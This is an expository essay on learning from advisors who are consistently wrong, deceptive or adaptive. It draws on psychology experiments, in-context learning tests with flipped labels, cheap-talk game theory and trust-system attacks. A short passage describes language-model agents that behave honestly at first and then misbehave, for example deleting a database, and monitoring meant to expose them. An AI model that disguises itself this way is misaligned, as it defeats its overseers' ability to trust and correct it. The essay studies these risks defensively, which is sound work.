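People do reverse advice that they should ignore. Vaz and Mata (2022), in *Failing to ignore the ignorant*, gave 101 participants 20 hard history questions with two possible answers each. Each question appeared with the answer of an earlier participant, described either as an expert in history or as completely ignorant of it. Both sources were right half the time. Participants agreed with the expert 8.07 times in 10 but with the ignorant person only 4.41 times in 10, whereas ignoring the advice would have led them to agree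 about 5 times in 10.

In another of their studies, students predicted how someone would do on ten two-choice questions about arts and culture. They expected an expert to get 8 right and an ignorant person 2.75.

Part of this pessimism has nothing to do with knowledge. When Vaz and Mata asked 191 people how many of ten coin tosses a person would guess correctly, the average answer was 4.55. For ten art history questions answered by someone who knew nothing about the subject, the average was 4.03. The coin-toss average was 0.45 below five, nearly half the art history shortfall of 0.97.

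Doing the opposite of what a pure guesser advises does no harm in itself, since the opposite answer is also right half the time. But it can lead listeners to ignore what they already know. Few people are also as ignorant as others suppose, and if an advisor is right 55% of the time, a listener who always does the opposite will be right 45% of the time.

### When bad arguments count as evidence

Yudkowsky's essay also claims that foolish arguments for an idea are no evidence against it. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a 2011 reply, mostly accepts this claim but considers it too strong. Some ideas attract supporters whether or not they are true, because they flatter a group or fit its doctrine. Once a listener learns this about an idea, the next person to assert it is less convincing.

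In the reply's example, one respected Mormon archaeologist reports evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and another reports evidence that Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines. The claims sound equally unlikely, but the first matches a belief the archaeologist already held from Mormonism, so the second deserves more attention.

In an invented example, a claim has a prior probability of 1%, and a scholar is 50 times as likely to publish it if it is true as if it is false. Publication raises the probability to 34%. If the listener learns that the scholar would have published it whether or not it was true, the probability drops back to 1%. According to the reply, it can't fall below that.

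That limit holds only if the assertion is just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. A commenter on the reply points out that a pathological liar's assertions can count against a claim. Another notes that a failed search is also evidence. If many people badly want to prove something, and would have an 80% chance of succeeding if it were true, their failure lowers a 1% probability to about 0.2%. Careful people who searched as hard and found nothing would lower it by the same amount, so the drop isn't due to the foolishness of the arguments.

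Finding out that a source is bad can even settle the question. A tank has 100 gauges, and exactly ten work. The working ones are always right, while the broken ones may show anything. Ninety gauges read "full" and ten read "empty". If the tank were empty, the ten that read "empty" would have to be the ten working ones. An engineer opens one of these and finds it broken, so the tank must be full. The broken gauge isn't connected to the tank, but finding it broken shows that the working gauges read "full".

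Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. Blanchard argues in *The Problem of Unwelcome Epistemic Company* that agreeing with disreputable people can be a reason to doubt one's own belief. Piovarchy replies that in the most persuasive examples, the believer also knows that many reliable people disagree, which is a better reason for doubt. The gauge example supports this reply, since the engineer could learn nothing from the broken gauge without knowing how many of the others worked.

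### Knowledge that comes out reversed

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out an advisor who has the knowledge but gives reversed answers. An annotator sorting email might misremember the instructions and use 1 for "spam" and 2 for "not spam" when it should be the opposite. They still read every message as carefully as anyone else, so reversing their labels recovers all of their work.

Misread rating scales can have the same effect. In German schools 1 is the best mark and 6 the worst, while in Polish schools 6 is the best and 1 the worst. A teacher who fills in one country's form by the other's rules will give an excellent pupil the lowest mark. Subtracting each mark from 7 corrects this. To notice the problem, the learner needs marks for pupils who are clearly good or bad, because in the middle of the scale the error only swaps 3 and 4.

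Sensors may be the most consistent of these advisors. Some door switches close an electrical circuit when the door shuts, and others open it. If an installer fits the wrong type, the alarm panel shows "open" for every shut door and "shut" for every open one. Opening the door once and checking the panel exposes the error. Because the switch has no motives and doesn't learn, its readings stay reversed until someone rewires it.

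When a question has more than two possible answers, a consistent error may shift the right answer instead of reversing it. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will work out 52 − 38 as 26. A learner can recover the correct answer, 14, by lowering the tens digit by one and subtracting the units digit from ten. But the same child answers 58 − 32 correctly, so the learner has to look at the digits in the problem to decide whether to apply this rule. A learner that sees the whole problem could do the subtraction itself and gains nothing from the child, which is the situation that worries Piovarchy.

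Well-informed advisors can also be consistently wrong for someone whose interests oppose theirs. Piovarchy describes a left-leaning Australian who knows little about the candidates for the US Supreme Court, but takes President Trump's choice of a candidate as a sign that the candidate is poor. The inference works because the president is good at finding judges who share his values, so his choices are mistaken only by the Australian's standards. In another of Piovarchy's examples, a university security guard thinks that scientists are part of a conspiracy and believes the opposite of whatever they say in their talks. Someone who can't attend the talks could reverse the guard's beliefs to learn what the scientists think, though asking the scientists would be simpler.

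A shared misconception is harder to exploit. Reno, Nevada, is farther west than San Diego, California, because the Californian coast slants towards the south-east, but many people think Reno is farther east because Nevada lies east of California. People who make this mistake have sound geographical knowledge, so a learner who reversed all their answers about maps would usually be wrong. It would do better to look for other questions that the same misconception would lead people to get wrong. After checking the answer for San Diego, it could expect people to be wrong about Reno and Los Angeles too. Comparing the advisors wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would all agree.

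### Reversed annotators in real data

Swapped labels and misread scales must happen in crowdsourcing, but published work gives little idea of how often. Raykar and Yu, Whitehill and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all tested their methods on artificial reversed labels, so their results don't show how many real people reverse labels.

Consistently wrong people are hard to count, partly because crowd workers often label only a few items each. Someone who guesses on five yes-or-no items has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five wrong, so among 1,000 guessers about 31 will look consistently wrong. An item that misleads everybody can also make a good annotator look bad. A credible count would need many verified items per person, and a second batch to check whether the people who seemed consistently wrong on the first still are.

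Some real advisors come close to being consistently wrong. In Fiedler's data, Mistral Large may have been slightly worse than chance at judging Gemma's answers, though it was more probably slightly better. The volunteers in Scherf and colleagues' study did make systematic mistakes, but the researchers had chosen misleading colours to cause them.

### Children and misleading signals

Developmental psychologists have run a version of the door game with young children. In Couillard and Woodward's *Children's comprehension of deceptive points* (1999), 30 children aged three to four and a half looked for a sticker hidden under one of two containers. Someone working with the experimenters gave a false clue, either by pointing at the empty container or by placing a marker on it. The children learned to look under the unmarked container, but they couldn't learn to look under the one that the person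 hadn't pointed at.

*Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (Jaswal, Croft and colleagues, 2010) found the same difference with speech. An experimenter misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was, either by telling them the wrong place or by putting an arrow there. All of them searched there at first. Those who saw the arrow quickly learned to search in the other place, while those who heard the false statement continued to believe it. In a second study, children were misled more often when they could see the speaker as well as hear her.

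These experiments show that children can use a signal that is always wrong, but they don't show what children think of the person who gives it. Mascaro and Sperber (2019) investigated this in *The pragmatic role of trust in young children’s interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, using two puppets and children aged three and four. The experimenter told the child that the first puppet was mean and didn't want the child to find a hidden pompom. This puppet always indicated the empty box, with a paper marker in one study and a cardboard arrow in the other. Then a second puppet, which the experimenter called nice and helpful, used the same signal. The table shows how often children chose the box that the puppet indicated.

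| Stage | Marker | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Mean puppet, before children saw any results | 62% | 75% |
| Mean puppet, after they had seen some results | 16% | 50% |
| Nice puppet, immediately afterwards | 20% | 66% |
| Nice puppet, other children who had not met the mean one | 62.5% | 94% |

The children in the marker study learned the reversal well, but then applied it to the nice puppet too. Mascaro and Sperber suggest that the children had concluded that the marker meant "empty", as they might work out the meaning of a new word, without ever distrusting the mean puppet. Such a learner links the error pattern to the signal rather than to the advisor. It will do well as long as everyone uses the signal in the same way, but will misread an honest advisor who uses it differently.

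The arrow results are less clear. These children had seen the outcome of only one or two rounds before the second stage. In that stage, 11 of the 28 children followed the arrow both times and 11 avoided it both times, which suggests that the 50% average didn't come from guessing. After the change of puppet, the group followed the arrow slightly more, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The only children who clearly continued to avoid the arrow were the 11 who had become less likely to follow it. They chose the indicated box 18% of the time. Because the researchers selected these children for their change in behaviour, that figure probably overstates how firmly the group had learned. The nice puppet also appeared in only two rounds, without feedback, and Mascaro and Sperber concede that the children may have been acting out of habit.

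In all three papers, children learned to reverse signals that had little or no fixed meaning for them. Pointing and speech were much harder to reverse, presumably because a three-year-old already has years of evidence about what they mean.

Warnings about the advisor don't help young children much either. Mascaro and Sperber describe earlier studies in which three-year-olds believed an informant even after hearing that he always lied. *Epistemology for Beginners* (2015), a study of how children aged two to five understand falsity, considers the possibility that young children can recognise false statements but their trust in speakers hides this ability. According to *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, children begin at around age five to mistrust informants who would gain from the children's loss, such as opponents in a game. Children who mistrust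 an informant can discard the advice, but they need a further step to reverse it.

### Adults with a misleading advisor

Experiments with adults mostly use advisors whose honesty changes. In a task that Behrens and colleagues introduced in 2008, people choose between a blue and a green rectangle. They have to learn from recent results which colour is more likely to be rewarded, and from experience whether to trust a confederate's suggestions. Behrens and colleagues found that people learn about the confederate much as they learn about the colours, by trial and error. *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* reuses the task with 290 rounds, with each rectangle worth between 1 and 100 points. The points complicate the measurement because a person may knowingly choose the less likely colour when it is worth more.

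*Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts* uses a related card game, adapted from work by Diaconescu and colleagues, that is closer to the door game. In each of 160 rounds, participants watch a video of an advisor holding up one of two colours, blue or green, and then predict which colour a card will be. The advisors had received information that was correct 80% of the time, and the experimenters had paid them to help in some phases and mislead in others. If the advisors always passed on this information in the helpful phases and always reversed it in the others, a participant who knew the phase could do equally well in both. But because the phases alternate, the game tests how fast people notice a change at least as much as whether they can use a stable reversal.

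*Integration of social cues and individual experiences during instrumental avoidance learning* (Pärnamets and Olsson, 2020) used partners whose behaviour didn't change. Participants chose between two options, one of which was more likely to give them an electric shock, while looking at a picture of a partner's face. Some partners predictably looked towards the harmful option, and others looked at either option at random. The same partners returned in later rounds with new options. The model that best explained people's choices learned how reliable each partner was separately from how safe each option was, and then combined the two. An agent that does this can apply what it has learned about an advisor to an unfamiliar situation, as Yamagata's agent did in Pac-Man. However, the children had to overcome the established meaning of pointing, while these participants had no such difficulty because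 a glance towards danger is a natural warning.

None of these experiments gives adults spoken recommendations that are always wrong. Adults can understand such a rule when someone explains it, but it is unclear how quickly they would discover it themselves, or whether they would keep using it when the advisor sounded sure.

### Flipped labels in language models

Language models can learn a task from examples in their prompt, without further training. Researchers can use this ability, called in-context learning, to test whether a model will accept a reversed meaning. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight models up to eight labelled examples before each question. In one condition, every label was wrong in a consistent way, so positive film reviews were labelled negative and negative ones positive. The models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters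 (the adjustable numbers in a model). The table shows results for one of them, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column is the share of its answers that matched the flipped labels.

| Task | Possible answers | Correct, no examples | Correct, 8 true examples | Correct, 8 flipped examples | Followed the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
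| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 2 | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 3 | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |

On film reviews, the model's accuracy with the flipped examples was about chance. A model that ignored the examples would have stayed above 90%, and one that learned the reversal would have given the reversed answer about as often. The averages cover five sets of examples, so the model may have mostly given the reversed answer with some sets and the correct one with others.

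For the sentence task, Krishna Kumar moved each label one place in a cycle of three, as the clockwise advisor does with directions. The model followed this rotation only 27% of the time, less than the 33% expected from guessing. On question pairs, the flipped examples improved the model's accuracy. It had scored below 50% without examples, perhaps because it gave one of the two answers far too often, and examples of any kind may have corrected that.

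Krishna Kumar relies most on another measure, the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. It was zero, but it would be zero for any model, because no answer can match two different labels. The last column is better evidence that these models failed to learn the reversal. But the prompt told the model to classify each review as positive or negative, and only the examples implied that the labels were reversed, so a model that kept the ordinary meanings was following its instructions.

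Other small models have done better. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) swapped category names, for instance replacing "hate" with "non-hate", and found that every model it tested improved with flipped examples on tasks that depend on the text in the prompt. Two of these models had only about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. But a model can improve with more examples without applying the reversal consistently.

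Model size probably matters too. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues found that very large models could learn flipped labels from a prompt, while smaller ones could not. Results from models with up to 12 billion parameters are a poor guide to what the leading models of 2026 would do, because the leading models are far more capable than any of those tested.

These experiments also differ from learning about an advisor. The flipped labels are given as examples of the task, not as recommendations from a named source whose record the model could use to interpret the next one. A direct test would put the door game in a prompt, with a record of what the advisor said and where the prize was, and count how often the model chose the other door. It would also include a second, honest advisor, to check whether the model reverses only the first advisor's recommendations.

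If the ordinary meanings of words do interfere with learning, a designer can remove those meanings. Krishna Kumar mentions symbol tuning, extra training in which arbitrary symbols replace the usual labels, so the model has to rely on the examples. A simpler method would replace "left" with "blue" and "right" with "green" before the learner sees the advice. The advice would then be more like the marker that three-year-olds learned to reverse.

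## When the error pattern changes or the advisor adapts

Unlike a miswired door switch, an advisor who wants the learner to lose would notice the learner reversing its advice and start telling the truth.

### An advisor who wants the learner to fail

Suppose the advisor in the door game knows where the prize is and wins whenever the learner loses. The advisor can win every round against a learner that always reverses by telling the truth, and against one that always follows by lying. More complicated rules don't help the learner if the advisor can predict them. For example, if the learner follows the advisor after a correct recommendation and reverses after a wrong one, the advisor can win every round by alternating between lies and the truth.

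The learner can protect itself by flipping a coin, which wins half the rounds whatever the advisor does. The advisor has a matching strategy. Let it say "left" with probability a when the prize is on the left and with probability b when the prize is on the right. A learner who knows both numbers can win with probability

½ + |a − b| / 2.

The advisor therefore does best to make a and b equal, so that it is equally likely to say "left" whichever door hides the prize. It can do this by telling the truth in a random half of the rounds, or by saying "left" every time. Either way, the advice carries zero bits of information about the prize. If the learner flips a coin, the two strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

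If the prize is on the right 70% of the time, the advice may carry some information, but never enough to improve the learner's choice. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, states more generally that when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium gives them the same payoffs as one with meaningless messages.

Advice can become worthless even if the advisor isn't hostile. Suppose someone pays the advisor each time the learner opens the left-hand door. The advisor never prefers the right-hand door, so it will always use whichever word is more likely to send the learner left, and the learner has no reason to listen. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025) prove in *When Can Communication Be Informative?* that with two actions, advice can influence the learner in equilibrium only if each action is sometimes the one that both sides prefer. This rule no longer holds with more than two actions,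 and they find cases where advice is informative even though the preferences are, in their term, perfectly misaligned.

Constant lying does make sense against a learner that can't reverse the advice it gets. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that averages the predictions of an honest advisor and a malicious one. Each time an advisor is wrong, the learner multiplies that advisor's weight by a fixed factor below 1. The paper proves that if the malicious advisor must choose all its predictions in advance, lying every time is close to optimal over a long run.

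Their formula also shows how much better such a learner could do. If the factor is 0.5, the honest advisor is right 80% of the time, and a completely wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1, the learner's expected loss over 100 rounds is about 21. The honest advisor's mistakes account for 20 of this, so the liar adds little. But a learner that could reverse the liar's advice would soon make almost no mistakes. A malicious advisor who watches the results can cause extra losses. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (2020) concludes that the standard weighting rule can't withstand such an advisor, while an adaptive version does better.

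A learner can guard against a hostile advisor without giving up the benefits of reversal by choosing at random in each round whether to follow or reverse the advice, and gradually shifting the odds towards whichever has worked better so far. With a standard version of this method, the learner's expected total over 1,000 rounds is at most 19 wins below the better of always following and always reversing. One of those two policies must win at least 500 rounds, so a hostile advisor can't push the learner's average below about 481 wins, provided it can't foresee the random choices. If the advisor is wrong nine times in ten, the learner wins at least 881 rounds on average.

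### Partly shared interests

Most advisors share some of the listener's interests but not all of them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses advice from such advisors. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk because the messages are free to send and lying carries no penalty.

Suppose a customer needs between 0 and 100 litres of paint, with every amount equally likely. Only the seller can work out the right amount, and the seller wants the customer to buy 10 litres more than that. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount bought and the amount that side prefers.

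If a faulty gauge always read 10 litres too high, the customer could subtract 10. But a seller who expects the customer to subtract 10 will add 20, and if the customer subtracts 20, the seller will add 30. The seller therefore can't credibly report an exact amount. Crawford and Sobel show that in every equilibrium, the seller in effect reveals only which of several ranges the true amount is in.

In this example, the seller can report one of two ranges, 0 to 30 litres or 30 to 100, and the customer buys the midpoint, 15 or 65 litres. If the customer needs exactly 30, the seller would like to sell 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The seller prefers to sell 15 if the need is smaller than 30 and 65 if it is larger, so the seller has no reason to lie. The customer's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from 29 litres without advice to 18.

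Each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the seller's bias. With a bias of 1 litre, at most seven ranges fit. With a bias of 25 litres or more, only one fits, so the customer learns nothing from the seller. More precise communication would benefit the seller as well as the customer, since the customer's errors hurt both.

These are the most informative outcomes, but they aren't guaranteed. If the customer ignores everything the seller says, the seller has no reason to say anything meaningful, so there is always also an equilibrium in which the seller conveys no information.

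A learner can sometimes avoid the bias by asking a question in which the advisor has no stake. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller wants to sell one of two products but doesn't mind which. Praise for both would be uninformative, but the seller can credibly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the buyer. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because even a slight preference for selling one product could determine what the seller says.

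### How many deceivers make advice useless

Wang and colleagues asked how much a buyer can learn from an advisor without knowing whether the advisor is honest or strategic. The advisor has dealt with a seller n times and reports how many transactions went well, so there are n + 1 possible reports, from 0 to n. Before the report, the buyer considers every true count equally likely. With probability p the advisor is honest and reports the true count. Otherwise the advisor is strategic and chooses its report to reveal as little as possible. The worst strategy for the buyer is the one that minimises the mutual information between the report and the true count.

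A report is useless if its probability is the same whatever the true count. When the true count is 3, the report "3" has a probability of at least p, because honest advisors give it. For "3" to be useless, it must also have a probability of at least p when the true count is something else. The same applies to each of the n + 1 reports. Their probabilities add up to 1, so

(n + 1)p ≤ 1, or p ≤ 1 / (n + 1).

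If honest advisors are more common than this, no strategy can remove all the information.

With two possible reports, as in the doors example, half the advisors would have to be strategic to make the reports useless. With 11 possible reports, about 91% would have to be. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the common belief that ratings stop being useful once half the advisors are dishonest.

Above the limit, a dishonest advisor does the most damage by always lying and choosing evenly among the n false reports. If n = 3 and 40% of advisors are honest, each report has a 40% chance of being true, and each of the three alternatives has a 20% chance. The report gives the buyer only 0.08 bits of information, but the buyer should still believe it even though most advisors are lying. The advisor at the junction who names random wrong directions follows the same strategy.

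Below the limit, a strategic advisor who always lied would reveal information, because reports would match the true count less often than chance. If n = 3 and only 10% of advisors are honest, 10% of reports would be true, compared with 25% by chance. To make up the difference, the strategic advisors have to tell the truth one time in six.

The card game with an ace, a king and a queen is the extreme case, because Bob tells the truth only when it serves him. Suppose Alice holds the king and Bob always lies, picking at random between the two cards he doesn't have. Alice can work out his card unless he names the king, which he does half the time. To hide his card completely, Bob can name each of the three cards a third of the time, whatever he holds, so that he tells the truth in one round out of three.

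Wang and colleagues turned this analysis into a method for buyers. The method assumes that strategic advisors follow the worst-case strategy and uses Bayes' rule to interpret their reports. In simulations, they compared it with BLADE, TRAVOS and a third model, MET, which searches for a network of trustworthy advisors and takes a weighted average of their ratings.

Under the worst-case strategy, the new method gave the correct probabilities, while the other three were overconfident. This result was almost inevitable, because the researchers supplied the true value of p and the method already assumed the right strategy. The test also put BLADE at a disadvantage, because it needs past reports to learn a table but received only one report in each run.

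Two further tests are more informative. In the first, the strategic advisors used 90 other strategies, ranging from random ones to the worst case. The new method still came closer to the true probabilities than the other methods, even though its assumption about the advisors was mostly wrong. In the second, the new method had to use estimates of p from TRAVOS or MET, and it was more accurate than whichever model had supplied the estimate.

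### Honest advice before a betrayal

An advisor can also be honest for a while and deceive later. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) calls this a camouflage attack and warns that models that assume stable behaviour may be vulnerable to it. *Attack under Disguise* presents an attack on the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the reliability of crowd workers from their answers. The attackers distort the results while hiding what they are doing.

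Suppose a learner weighs all past rounds equally and has seen 50 correct recommendations from an advisor. If the advisor then starts lying, the learner will keep following it for about 50 more rounds, until the lies outnumber the correct recommendations, and then start reversing the advice. By then the learner has won 50 rounds and lost 50, as it would expect from guessing. Building trust before lying therefore gains the advisor little if every round matters equally, but it helps if the advisor can save its lies for the rounds with the highest stakes. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who build a reputation by providing accurate information, and describes when they benefit from exploiting that reputation.

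Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, compared camouflage with every other way of mixing truth and lies over a series of n positive or negative ratings. An advisor is honest throughout with probability p. A strategic advisor's next choice can depend on which of its earlier ratings were true. The researchers again measured harm by how little information the ratings carry.

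If the user can never check past ratings, a history of honesty doesn't help the advisor, and camouflage does no more harm than the best fixed mixture of truth and lies. If the user can check every rating afterwards, the strategic advisor does the most harm by making the whole record look like a series of coin flips. For example, with two ratings and 20% of advisors honest, the most harmful strategy is to tell the truth in the first rating 37.5% of the time. After a true first rating, the strategic advisor tells the truth in the second 17% of the time, and after a lie, half the time. To the user, every rating then has a 50% chance of being true, whatever came before.

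This disguise works only if honest advisors are very rare. An honest advisor's ratings are always true, while n ratings chosen by coin flip are all true with probability 1/2ⁿ. If the share of honest advisors is above 1/2ⁿ, all-true records are more common than chance would produce, and the user learns something. The limit is 25% for two ratings, 3% for five and 0.1% for ten. Wang and colleagues' numerical results suggest that the limit is the same for users whose checks are unreliable, as long as the checks are better than guessing.

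Camouflage is far from the most harmful strategy by this measure. Suppose half the advisors are honest and the user can check each of five ratings afterwards. If the strategic advisors use camouflage, switching from truth to lies at some point, the ratings carry 4 of a possible 5 bits. Under the most harmful strategy, they carry about 1.5. To do the most harm, strategic advisors should never tell the truth more than half the time, even at the start.

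But the measure assumes an ideal user who knows the advisor's strategy, including when the advisor will switch. Such a user loses only the one bit needed to find out which kind of advisor it has. A real learner doesn't know when the switch will come, and the measure also weights every rating equally. The result is a good reason not to test a system against camouflage alone, but a learner that faces one very high-stakes decision should still worry about camouflage.

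Some defences rely on catching the advisor soon after the switch. *A two-level solution to fight against dishonest opinions in recommendation-based trust systems* (2020) acknowledges that its method, which weights advisors by their credibility, is vulnerable for a short time after they change. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) proposes a system for teams of language-model agents that checks every message and records each agent's violations. It argues that these records will expose a disguised agent once it starts to misbehave. That may be soon enough when a bad message does little damage, but it is too late if the first one deletes a database.

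An advisor with a bad record can also open a new account. In the models that *Safeguarding E-Commerce* examines, newcomers start with a neutral trust value of 0.5. A learner that reverses bad advice then loses both a warning and a source of information. In *Quantifying Robustness of Trust Systems against Collusive Unfair Rating Attacks*, Wang, Muller and colleagues study groups in which the user knows how many advisors are dishonest, but not which ones. Suppose two of four advisors always report the opposite of what they saw. The four ratings carry the full 4 bits if the user knows which two are lying, but only 1.4 bits if the user doesn't, because any of six pairs could be the liars.

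### Advisors who change innocently

An advisor may also change for reasons unrelated to the learner. For example, an annotator might reread the instructions, or a technician might replace a miswired door switch without telling anyone that the software has been reversing the switch's readings. The software then turns the new switch's correct readings into false ones.

A learner that weighs its whole record equally is slow to adjust when an advisor's error pattern changes. If an advisor has been wrong nine times in ten for 1,000 rounds and then becomes right nine times in ten, the learner will need about another 1,000 rounds before it stops reversing the advice. This delay grows with the number of rounds for which reversing worked.

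One remedy is a forgetting factor. Before adding each new result, the learner multiplies its counts of right and wrong recommendations by a number λ slightly below 1, so old results lose influence over time. With λ = 0.95, a result from 14 rounds ago counts about half as much as a new one. If an advisor changes from 90% wrong to 90% right, the learner stops reversing the advice once results from after the change make up about half the weight in its record.

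Faster forgetting makes the estimates noisier, which matters most for weak advisors. The last column of the table shows roughly how often a learner would mistakenly follow an advisor who is wrong 60% of the time instead of reversing the advice.

| Forgetting factor λ | Rounds until the learner stops reversing | Wrong direction with a 60%-wrong advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 10% |
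| 0.99 | 69 | 0.2% |
| 1 (no forgetting), after 1,000 rounds | 1,000 | almost never |

Change detection avoids some of this trade-off. The learner keeps its old estimate and separately tests whether it still holds. In a simple version, a score starts at zero, rises by one when the advisor is right and falls by one when it is wrong, but never drops below zero. As long as the advisor is wrong nine times in ten, the score stays near zero. If the score reaches four, the learner discards the old record and starts again.

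If the advisor becomes right nine times in ten, this test takes about five rounds to detect the change, and a false alarm occurs about once in 9,000 rounds. For an advisor who goes from 60% wrong to 60% right, keeping false alarms about as rare would require a threshold of 16, and detection would take about 70 rounds. The test works best for sudden changes of a kind the designer expected. A forgetting factor may work better if the advisor improves gradually, and a separate test for each situation may work better if the advisor improves in only some of them.

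Both remedies require the learner to keep checking the advice against results. If the learner sees behind the doors in only one round out of ten, detecting a change takes ten times as many rounds. A learner that has stopped listening to an advisor will never notice an improvement, so it should occasionally consult the advisor again.

Neither remedy protects the learner from a hostile advisor who knows the learner's rule. Such an advisor can track the learner's counts or score, predict whether the learner will follow or reverse the advice, and choose advice that leads to the wrong answer. The learner would also need to randomise whether it follows or reverses the advice.

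### Errors that appear only at an irreversible choice

A learner must survive the first few examples to adapt to an error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The learner can't tell which is which without further information, and once it tries one, it can't correct a mistake.

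Their solution lets the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. The agent asks when a situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

This guarantee only measures the agent against the mentor, so an agent that chooses Hell still satisfies it if the mentor would have chosen Hell too. Plaut and colleagues also describe a 2019 result by Kosoy, in which the agent can eventually do better than a suboptimal mentor. That result requires the mentor to take only safe actions and to have some chance of taking the best one. A mentor who always chooses Hell meets neither condition.

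The learner could reverse such a mentor's advice if it had already learned the direction of the error elsewhere. But a record from everyday choices may be weak evidence about a rare one. For example, a guide who has been right at 1,000 ordinary forks in the path may still be wrong about the one that leads over a cliff, perhaps because the bridge there collapsed last week.

Work on delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can hand decisions over to an advisor, gives an example where even constant access to a fairly sensible advisor isn't enough. A machine has three buttons, A, B and C. Pressing A or B has no visible effect. Pressing C for the first time starts a reward period about as long as the time before it, and after that the machine never gives rewards again. The chance of a reward in each round of that period equals the share of earlier presses that were A in one possible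 world, and the share that were B in the other.

The advisor knows which world it is in and when to press C, but until then it chooses between A and B by flipping a coin. If there are 100 presses before C, each wrong press loses about one of 100 possible rewards, so no single mistake looks serious, although together they lose about half of the possible reward.

The learner sees the same things in both worlds until somebody presses C, because the buttons have no visible effect and the advisor's coin flips don't depend on the world. If the learner presses only A, it gets about 100 rewards in one world and none in the other. If it divides its presses evenly, it gets about 50 in both, and no strategy can guarantee more. The learner can probably tell from the reward which world it is in, but by then it can't change the presses that determined that reward.

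A more decisive advisor wouldn't necessarily help. An advisor that recommends A every time may be honest in the world that rewards A, or consistently wrong in the world that rewards B. This is the sign ambiguity again, and the first reward that could resolve it comes only after C. The learner needs an anchor it can use before then, such as a verified record of the advisor's recommendations on similar machines, or a second, expendable machine.

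## Choosing between discarding, discounting and reinterpreting

A learner who suspects that its advisor has changed can keep reversing the advice, start following it, give it less weight or ignore it. Suppose the learner in the door game now has its own evidence, such as faint noises from behind the doors, and picks the correct door 60% of the time without advice. Its advisor used to be wrong 95% of the time. Either that is still true, or the advisor is now right 95% of the time.

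| Response | What the learner has to know | Wins in 100 if the old pattern holds | Wins in 100 if it has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | The advisor is right more often than the learner | 5 | 95 |
| Discount (follow in half the rounds) | Roughly how often the advisor is right | 32.5 | 77.5 |
| Discard | The advice isn't worth having | 60 | 60 |
| Reverse | The direction of the error, and that it persists | 95 | 5 |

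Only discarding the advice gives the same result whether or not the advisor's old pattern holds. Discounting reduces the harm from a bad advisor, but while the pattern holds, it is still much worse than discarding.

### Why free advice should never hurt

In theory, the learner never needs to discard anything. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility (the average payoff, weighted by how probable each outcome seems) can't expect to lose by looking at free information before choosing. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates this with a race between two horses, A and B, that seem equally likely to win. A correct bet gains $1 and a wrong one loses $2, so the best choice is not to bet. But if A has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain and B has a 3/4 chance in sunshine, an accurate weather forecast makes a bet worth 25 cents on average.

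If r is a report and U(a) is the payoff of action a, the theorem states that

Σ P(r) max_a E[U(a) | r] ≥ max_a E[U(a)].

The left side is what the learner expects if it hears the report before choosing, and the right side is what it expects if it chooses without waiting for it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) gives a short proof that the left side is at least as large. After each possible report, the best action is at least as good as the one the learner would have taken without it, so the same holds for the average over all reports.

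The theorem also covers advice from liars. Neth points out that someone who listens to a stranger at the racetrack learns only what the stranger says about which horse is likely to win. The listener can then interpret the stranger's words in whatever way the stranger's record supports.

### When free advice does harm

Good's theorem is about what the learner expects, given its own beliefs. A learner who is 95% sure the old pattern holds expects to win 90.5 rounds in 100 by reversing the advice, but it will win only 5 if the advisor has changed.

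Too few observations can produce such misplaced confidence. Suppose one advisor in 20 is wrong 95% of the time and the other 19 guess. If the learner checks an advisor twice and finds it wrong both times, the probability that this is the consistently wrong advisor is still only 16%. Reversing its advice would win 57 rounds in 100, fewer than the learner wins alone. After three mistakes out of three, reversing would win 62 in 100. An ideal Bayesian would therefore wait for the third mistake, but a learner that takes the observed error rate of 100% as the true one would start reversing too early.

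Neth argues that the theorem also requires the learner to be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Without that certainty, a learner can rationally refuse free advice, even if it would have updated correctly. For example, the learner at the doors may know that the advisor is still wrong 95% of the time, but worry that it will follow the advice under time pressure instead of reversing it. If it thinks the chance of doing this is above 39%, it should refuse the advice.

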